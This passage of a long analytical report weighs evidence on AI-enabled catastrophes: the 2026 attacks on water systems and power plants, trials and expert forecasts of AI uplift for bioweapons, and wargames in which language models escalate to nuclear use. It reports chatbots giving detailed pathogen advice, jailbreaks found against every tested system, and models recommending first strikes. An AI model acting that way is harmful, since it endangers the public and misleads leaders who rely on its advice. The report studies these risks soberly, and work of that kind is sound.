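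The ranges also make an attacker's job easier than it would be in a well-defended company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is monitoring it, no security software blocks the attack, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Over a long attack, the risk of detection would make a large difference. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of catching the intruder at each of 32 steps, the intruder would get through all of them unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), and a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to about 12 per cent. However, real attackers can try many targets and need only one to be careless.

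Tests on a simulated plant cannot show for certain how real machinery would behave. A generator might break, trip a safety device or keep running. Some researchers have since tested the devices themselves. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking the controllers that water utilities use, which is a much weaker result than carrying out the attack.

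Terrorists would also need access to a capable model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, trail the leading models. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and a shorter one since. It cautions that these measurements don't show whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's more recent jump in capability.

### The attacks of July 2026

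The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes how hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, so its staff ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency.

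At the end of July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned of disruption to water systems in at least seven states, including flooding and loss of water pressure, according to *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026). By mid-August the number of states had reached at least 12, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knew of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that hackers had targeted in July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, though many of them may have lost no service.

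Attackers changed passwords to lock water system operators out of their controllers. CISA says some utilities told customers to boil their water and ran their plants by hand for a long time. But officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

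In the same month, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The Telegraph blamed hackers linked to Iran. The British government confirmed the incident but had not formally blamed anyone by 24 August (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). The Financial Times described the plant as a peaker, which supplies short bursts of extra power. Many peakers run for only a few hours a week. The shutdown had no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*.

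American officials suspected Iran of the water attacks as well. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* mentions a memo to utilities that linked the Minnesota attacks to a campaign CISA had earlier attributed to Iran-affiliated hackers. But at the end of July, investigators were still considering whether someone else had made the attacks look Iranian.

None of these accounts includes evidence that the attackers used AI. The August warning about AI-generated scripts concerns Siemens controllers, whereas the FBI and EPA said the water attacks involved Rockwell Automation controllers. One group could be behind both, but nobody has published proof. The water attacks didn't require AI, because many utilities had connected their controllers directly to the internet, where ordinary hackers could reach them.

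### The claim about French refrigerators

A senior American official has made a specific claim about AI in another case. In mid-October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops and let the food spoil overnight. They also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with what the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI called "moderate effects". On 9 November, the agency blamed Iranian military hackers. According to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026), its evidence included the servers and other infrastructure the hackers had used, a connection to a propaganda outlet, and traces of Farsi. Iran called the accusations baseless.

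Three days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience at the Heritage Foundation in Washington that the attackers had used a Chinese AI model. He presented no evidence in the remarks quoted by The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*, and he spoke of 150 shops, not 700. Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc* points out that he did not name the model either. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quotes a Chinese professor who complains that Bessent gave no public technical evidence. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter. Bessent also had an interest, since he was about to hold talks on AI with Chinese officials.

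ANSSI's clues concern who carried out the attack, not which software wrote the commands. Bessent may have had intelligence he couldn't share, and the claim isn't far-fetched, since many users of the ARTEX hacking framework had connected it to Chinese models. Without evidence, though, a forecaster shouldn't count the French attacks as AI-assisted sabotage.

### Intent and restraint

If Iran was responsible, these attacks were state sabotage, yet they did very little damage compared with the scenario in *Business Blackout*. The attackers may have done all they could, or they may have chosen not to do far more. Both explanations fit the events equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts because a country that is holding back can suddenly decide to escalate.

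There is reason to think that states hold back. In 2025, Leatherman described "a sense of mutually assured destruction" between the United States and Iran, and said that destroying infrastructure would tend to cross a red line. Spoiling food probably does not cross it. Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster NPR thought the refrigerator attacks fitted Iran's wish to reassert its power abroad, according to KIOS's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026), and a country can do that without starting a war.

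A terrorist group with no territory has less to lose than a government, and it may want the catastrophe that a government would avoid. So far, the most capable attackers seem to be states, which have reasons for restraint. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in April 2026 that hostile states were directly or indirectly behind most of the nationally significant incidents his teams handled, according to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*. Much of the worry about AI is that it could give the same abilities to people who lack those reasons for restraint.

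### Decades of warnings and a quiet record

Warnings about cyberterrorism date back to at least 1991, when a US National Research Council report suggested that tomorrow's terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. In 2012, the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Since then, no terrorist group is publicly known to have killed people on a large scale or blacked out a city by hacking. Western governments blame Russian state hackers for the Ukrainian outages. In June 2025, after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, two pro-Palestinian groups said they had attacked more than a dozen aviation firms, banks and oil companies. They had tried to overload websites and online networks.

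Sceptics can fairly say that people with strong motives have had more than thirty years to try cyberterrorism and have kept using guns, lorries and bombs. Those weapons are cheap and reliable, and their effects look horrifying on television, whereas a computer attack takes months and may fail without anyone noticing.

Thirty years without such an attack is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of an attack were 10 per cent each year, there would still be a 4 per cent chance of seeing none in thirty years (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out only yearly chances of about 10 per cent or more. Even this assumes that conditions stayed the same throughout. If AI has recently made the necessary skills easier to acquire, most of those years came before that change and are weaker evidence about the risk now.

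If AI makes the skills for an attack easier to acquire, the added risk depends on what was holding terrorists back. Suppose 20 groups want to black out a city, only one has the skill, and a skilled group has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. The chance of a blackout is then 2 per cent a year. If AI gives all 20 groups the skill, the chance rises to about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰), even though nobody's motives have changed. But if only one group ever wanted to cause a blackout and it already had the skill, spreading the skill makes no difference.

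The July attacks give the sceptics some support. Hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard have targeted water systems since at least 2023, often through controllers that anyone could find on the internet. Terrorists could have attacked the same targets without much expertise, but apparently didn't bother. However, a group with no interest in locking operators out of a small-town water plant might still want to black out New York, which remains far harder. The apparent lack of terrorist attacks so far is therefore little reassurance, though this argument doesn't show that the danger is large.

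### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders are using AI too. Over two weeks, staff at AISI used several leading models to search a test version of their research platform for faulty settings, and found and fixed several real problems. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, plans a national system of AI agents that would spot threats to critical infrastructure, but expects to need up to five years to get it working.

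Large organisations with security teams will gain most from such tools. A small water utility may not know that its controllers are exposed. The August advisory warned that some owners don't, because outside contractors set up the remote access. An AI tool can't fix a controller that nobody has told it to check. CISA tells utilities to take the controllers off the internet, which is the most urgent remedy and a long-established one.

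Human staff also mattered in July. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* credits the water plants' IT teams with isolating the affected systems and preventing major risks to public health. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may therefore vary from town to town, depending on who is on duty and whether anyone still knows how to run the pumps by hand. National averages would hide these differences, and attackers can look for the weakest town.

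### Cascading failures

A generator that stops can overload neighbouring generators and make them shut down too. Without electricity, water pumps and petrol stations stop working, and backup generators run out of fuel. In August 2003, an accident cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Power lines in Ohio had sagged into trees, and the software that should have warned the operators had failed. Lloyd's modelled the spread of its hypothetical blackout on this accident.

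A simple calculation shows why cascades are so hard to predict. Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average, with r below 1. One initial failure then leads to an average total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

The total is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9, and 20 if r is 0.95. A forecaster who put r at 0.9 when it was really 0.95 would therefore expect only half the real damage. On actual grids, r isn't constant. It rises on hot afternoons when many people have the air conditioning on, and it falls when operators cut off some customers in time to save the rest. The British generator ran so rarely that its loss set off no other failures.

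### Why rare extremes dominate

Cascades help to produce a pattern in which most attacks cost little and a very few could cost enormous sums. An average hides the difference. Take two dangers:

- a 10 per cent chance each year of losing $10 billion
- a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 trillion, about as much as in the worst version of *Business Blackout*

The expected cost is $1 billion a year in both cases, but the smaller loss happens about once a decade, so companies can budget for it, insurers can price it, and engineers can learn from the last one. The trillion-dollar loss has a 97 per cent chance of not happening in thirty years, so an official could spend a career preparing for it and never see it.

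At $1 billion a year, it would take a thousand years to save enough to cover the larger loss. In the most extreme version of *Business Blackout*, insurers pay only $71.1 billion, about 7 per cent of the damage. It would help more to have spares of equipment that takes months to build, fuel for hospitals, crews who have practised restarting a dead grid, and a government that can borrow heavily at short notice. Most of these have to be in place before the attack.

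The rare loss can outweigh the common one if its annual probability is a fraction of a percentage point higher than people think. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance implied by the insurers' 1-in-200 benchmark, a trillion-dollar loss has an expected cost of $5 billion a year, five times that of the common loss. At 0.02 per cent, the expected cost is $200 million a year. Thirty years without such a loss would be likely at either rate, so we can't tell from experience which is right.

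## A pandemic made with the help of AI

In this scenario, a person or small group wants to kill many people but lacks the training to make a biological weapon. AI gives them enough of the missing knowledge to produce and release a dangerous pathogen, and health authorities fail to contain the outbreak. Because the disease is contagious, it keeps spreading after the attack and can reach countries the attackers never meant to harm.

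### The stages of an attack

David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term survival, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have deep biological expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give them that expertise. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants, who had used several chatbots for tasks that included designing explosives.

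The next stage is knowledge, where the claims about AI are strongest. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed answers about obtaining genetic material, modifying pathogens and releasing them, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. Reading an alarming answer also isn't enough to tell whether the method it describes would work.

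An attacker then needs materials, and AI might help coordinate orders from companies that sell synthetic DNA and laboratories that do parts of a project for a fee. But these suppliers can refuse suspicious customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which aim to deter bioterrorism.

Laboratory work comes next, and most of the research on AI concerns this stage. People hope or fear that a chatbot can work out why an experiment failed, as a tutor would. After the release, the spread of the disease depends on the pathogen, how people behave and how fast the authorities respond. AI could help the defenders at this stage. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in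 commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing and access to their models.

Forecasters have no past case to learn from. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has, on its own, started a biological weapons project, obtained materials or released a pathogen. Transformer says that people haven't yet used AI to carry out a biological attack either.

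### A forecast that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that tried to quantify the danger. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. They estimated how likely it was that human action, with or without AI, would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

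The median expert gave 0.3 per cent. Participants also made forecasts that assumed AI had reached a particular ability. The median expert's figure rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Either number looks small for a single year. If the yearly probability is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

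That comes to about 3 per cent for the lower figure and 14 per cent for the higher one. However, the experts gave a figure only for 2028, and few people expect AI to remain unchanged for ten years.

The test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, helped develop it. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 per cent in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Most participants in the forecasting study had not expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

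The exact date is somewhat uncertain, because a later article, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, describes scores of 55 to 61 per cent as on a par with top teams, well above o3's score. But even the newer models reached that level years earlier than forecast.

The risk may not have risen to 1.5 per cent a year. Someone who imagines AI passing the test years early may also imagine rapid progress in everything else, so the higher figure may not measure the effect of passing this one test. A second survey supports that doubt. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute questioned another 77 people after o3's result. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although the condition for the higher forecast had already been met. The comparison is loose, because the two groups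 were different and the second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that experts react less strongly to a test result than they say they would.

The median expert in the first study put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if three safeguards were also in place: developers kept their models' weights private, developers prevented jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

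Those conditions hold only in part. Capable open-weight models are already available. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding a jailbreak for every system it tested that worked across many kinds of harmful request. For biological misuse, finding one took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later, which is progress on closed models. In October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the effect.

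### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, a trial they describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that lacked the usual filters against dangerous biological requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

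For eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did.

We can learn very little from a gap of one person. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

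They therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter, but a tenfold effect looks very unlikely for these models and users.

There were other signs that AI helped modestly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and people in that group who attended nearly every session did significantly better at growing cells. But over the weeks they became less convinced that AI was helping them, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

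The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with AI. Participants received their materials and a working laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish, so a real attacker would have a harder job. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and the patience to become good at using AI. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though many models can use photographs to help with a failed experiment.

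### Later models and trained users

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Setting it up had taken four people more than a year. A careful study will therefore usually describe models that companies have since replaced. He also stresses that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do work he couldn't otherwise do. It didn't test whether AI helps a team of trained scientists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. He expects studies of such teams to be much harder to run.

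AISI's results look more worrying, though its report covers models only up to October 2025. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This overstates the difference if it is read as a ratio of probabilities. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54 per cent of the AI group did. That would still be a large effect, but it applies to written plans rather than laboratory work.

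AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, so readers can't compare this result with the trial's 5.2 per cent. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells, the only task for which they checked. Even where a link exists, AI use may not explain the success, because persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often.

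Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 stated that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

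Developers use such thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. These decisions are poor evidence of how likely an attack is, because failing to rule out such help is much weaker than showing that it happens, and the trial's novices got no significant help on the main outcome from models of that period. The precautions still make sense as policy, because a company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would have released several more models in the meantime.

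Test scores are no longer much use as a warning. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, gives scores between 48.3 and 61 per cent for the models it compares on a virology test about human pathogens. A score of 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert. When every leading model passes, the test can't show which of them, if any, is dangerous. The report says that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

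### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that published instructions have existed for decades, and that biologists learn to carry them out by watching someone experienced and failing many times. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately takes practice. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, says in the Hindustan Times article that getting a virus out of genetic material is much harder than it sounds. If the sceptics are right, a better chatbot would give a novice better instructions but not the practical skill to follow them.

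The trial's low success rates fit this view, but some details don't. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, although experts had expected this to depend heavily on skills passed on in person. SecureBio and the think tank RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found, according to Homeland Security Newswire's list, that the AI often gave wrong advice, so a lack of manual skill wasn't the only obstacle. Unlike a lack of manual skill, wrong advice can be corrected by developers in the next model.

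Machines might also do some of the manual work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. The example shows that the need for hands-on skill is not a permanent barrier. But a terrorist is unlikely to have equipment nearly that good, and if he used someone else's laboratory, its owners could check what he ordered.

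*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticised research on the subject as young, often speculative and weak in its methods. The trial addresses part of that criticism. The sceptics still have a good case about novices in 2025, but their case about trained people using later models is much less certain.

### From test scores to attacks

To predict real attacks from test scores, a forecaster has to know how test scores relate to success in a laboratory, and how laboratory success relates to attacks.

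On the first link, experts have made predictions that can be checked. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents, before the results were known, how many of the trial's participants would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

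The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but their median forecasts imply that AI would double the chance of success. The virologists' median forecasts imply an increase of only a third, which is closer to what the trial suggests. They overestimated beginners' ability more than AI's effect. There were only 17 virologists, so this may be due to chance.

Novices miss some of the information a model could give them, even before they enter a laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices using AI scored 28 per cent, while the latest models working alone scored 55 per cent or more. The novices may have used weaker models, but they probably also asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers.

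There are no attacks to check predictions about the second link against, so Parry and colleagues had to ask people for their judgement. The median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 5 per cent with the internet alone, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded.

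One way to interpret these answers is to assume that part of the 0.3 per cent risk comes from novices and rises in proportion to their success, while the rest stays the same because it comes from states, trained scientists and laboratory accidents, which the survey also counted as human-caused. A fivefold rise in novices' success then takes the total to 0.7 per cent only if novices account for 0.1 per cent and everything else for 0.2 (5 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7). With the same split, a tenfold rise would give 1.2 per cent, close to the forecasters' own figure. If this interpretation is right, the forecasters attribute only about a third of the risk to novices, so even a perfect study of novices would leave most of it unexplained.

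After learning the real results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. The answers later moved closer together, but by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so the narrower range does not necessarily mean they knew more.

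Some warnings are even harder to assess. In September 2026, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he anticipated a dramatic advance in AI's biological abilities, and "potentially" either a serious disruption of a commercial system or a large bioweapon incident within a year. Because he said "potentially", he would not be wrong if neither the disruption nor the bioweapon incident occurred.

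### The size of an outbreak

Even with a reliable probability, the number of deaths would be uncertain. The forecasters' estimate covers epidemics with any death toll of 100,000 or more. At a probability of 0.3 per cent a year, the expected toll is 300 deaths a year if such epidemics kill 100,000 people on average, and 30,000 if they kill 10 million.

Small differences in how easily a disease spreads have very large effects on the number of cases. Each failure on a power grid causes fewer than one more on average, so the total stays finite, but each case in a growing epidemic causes more than one. If each case causes 1.3 others, a single case leads to about 190 new cases in the twentieth round of infection, and if each causes 1.5, it leads to about 3,300. Immunity and changes in behaviour eventually slow the growth, but nobody can say in advance how soon. An attacker couldn't reliably predict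 the spread either. His pathogen might die out after a few cases or infect the people he claimed to be fighting for.

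## AI advice that pushes a military crisis towards nuclear use

A nuclear war could start between two governments that both want to avoid one, whereas espionage, sabotage and bioterrorism all involve someone who means to do harm.

Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting over an island. Both use AI to read satellite images and intercepted messages, estimate the other side's next move, and draft options for their leaders. One system interprets missile trucks leaving a base as preparation for an attack, although the rival is only moving them out of danger. It recommends striking first. The rival's system detects the preparations for that strike and also recommends striking first. Staff on either side could find the mistake in a day, but their leaders believe they have 15 minutes to decide.

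### Advice and the authority to launch

In this scenario, AI advises leaders but does not control the weapons. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, distinguish AI that advises people from AI that can act on its own authority. They think advice is probably safer, but warn that people with too much information to absorb may come to approve whatever the system proposes. A president would then still have formal authority, but the software would in effect make the decision.

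Automating the launch itself is an older idea. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Under certain conditions, the system could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator.

A government might also automate a launch to make its threats more believable, since its leader could no longer back down at the last moment. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* describes an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens. In their hypothetical crisis, Russia attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence if an automated system controlled the strike. The effect is modest,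 since most participants gave the same answer either way, but it gives governments a reason to automate launches or falsely claim that they have.

### The early wargames

Rivera and colleagues ran some of the first wargames played entirely by language models. In each game, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three settings: one without a starting conflict, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. They played ten games for each combination of model and setting.

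GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear action. When there was no starting conflict, GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21 per cent of its actions. This came to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game, though a few very violent games could account for most of them. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without training in following instructions or avoiding harm, chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, once with the stated reason "We have it! Let's use it."

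### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the study that drew the most attention, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

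Each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number but didn't show the numbers to the models. All-out conventional war was 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and strategic nuclear war was 1,000.

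At least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 of the 21 games, which is where the 95 per cent figure in the headlines comes from. In 76 per cent of games, a side went as far as threatening a strategic strike, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with one.

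### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne labels every option from 450 upwards as nuclear use, but two of those options are threats: targeting the enemy's cities while demanding surrender, and preparing a strategic strike as a last warning. A game could therefore count as nuclear use without a nuclear explosion. Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting weapons on alert, in 95 per cent of games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* applies that figure to strikes in one sentence and to signalling in another.

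The rules also pushed the games towards escalation. Once a side chose any nuclear option, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an "accident" would raise its choice by one to three steps. Accidents never lowered a choice. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and points out that they caused two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme options. Gemini chose all-out war in the third, but the scenario's briefing stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

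Escalation was also a good way to win, because the side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Both sides could lose military forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score.

Even for this tournament, 20 games out of 21 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76 per cent to nearly 100. Another thousand games would narrow that range, but we would know no more about how a real crisis differs from the game.

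### The same model in other tests

Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise on the last move of a board game. Only the model's own side has nuclear weapons, a launch guarantees victory, and the instructions never mention civilians. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) posed written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended one of five options, which were not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

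| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis | Reached 450 or higher in 9 of 14 games |
| Touchent | Advise on one move in a game that a launch always wins | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options in a written crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The same model looks restrained or reckless depending on the test. Part of the gap between Payne's and Jensen's results arises because Payne counts games and Jensen counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). The rest probably comes from differences in the rules, the briefings and the other models.

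Results can vary as much within a single test. When the two sides in Touchent's game were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English but 17 per cent in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. For 24 per cent of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once wouldn't see this variation.

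### Comparisons with people

None of these three studies had human players. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier wargame by Max Lamparth and others about a crisis between the United States and China, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That wargame is the most relevant comparison with humans, but it had no nuclear options and used models from 2024 or earlier.

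Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They also offer a plausible reason for the escalation, which is that models learn from strategic writing that covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Models also learn from official statements that exaggerate a state's willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if rivals believe the state would use them.

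This is a good objection to using such games to predict wars run by people. It is a weaker objection to using them for this scenario, which depends partly on what the models would recommend. But a real adviser could also suggest consulting allies, sending a private message or waiting for more information, and none of these was among the five options in Jensen's test.

### From a game to a yearly risk

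Every game in Payne's tournament began with a crisis between nuclear powers, and nobody stood between the model and the weapons. To estimate the yearly risk of a nuclear strike caused by AI advice, a forecaster would have to multiply at least three numbers:

chance of a crisis × chance that the AI recommends nuclear use × chance that the leader follows the recommendation.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a military crisis in which an AI advises leaders, and that they would follow advice to use nuclear weapons one time in a hundred. If the AI recommended nuclear use in 95 per cent of crises, the yearly risk of leaders following that advice would be about 1 in 2,100. If it did so in 2 per cent, the risk would be 1 in 100,000. If leaders followed the advice one time in ten, both risks would be ten times as high. Some of these leaders might have launched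 without the AI, so even a calculation using accurate figures could overstate how much risk the advice added.

The simulations help estimate only the middle number. There is little evidence about how far leaders would follow an AI's advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The experiment varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, so it doesn't show how much they would trust their own.

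The death toll would depend on where the fighting stopped. An exchange against cities could kill thousands of times as many people as one strike on a military base, though both would count as nuclear use. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 18 per cent of actions at the tactical nuclear threshold, but those opponents were AI models, and the rules rewarded them for escalating further.

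### False alarms

Forecasters have to rely on near misses, such as one in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alert.

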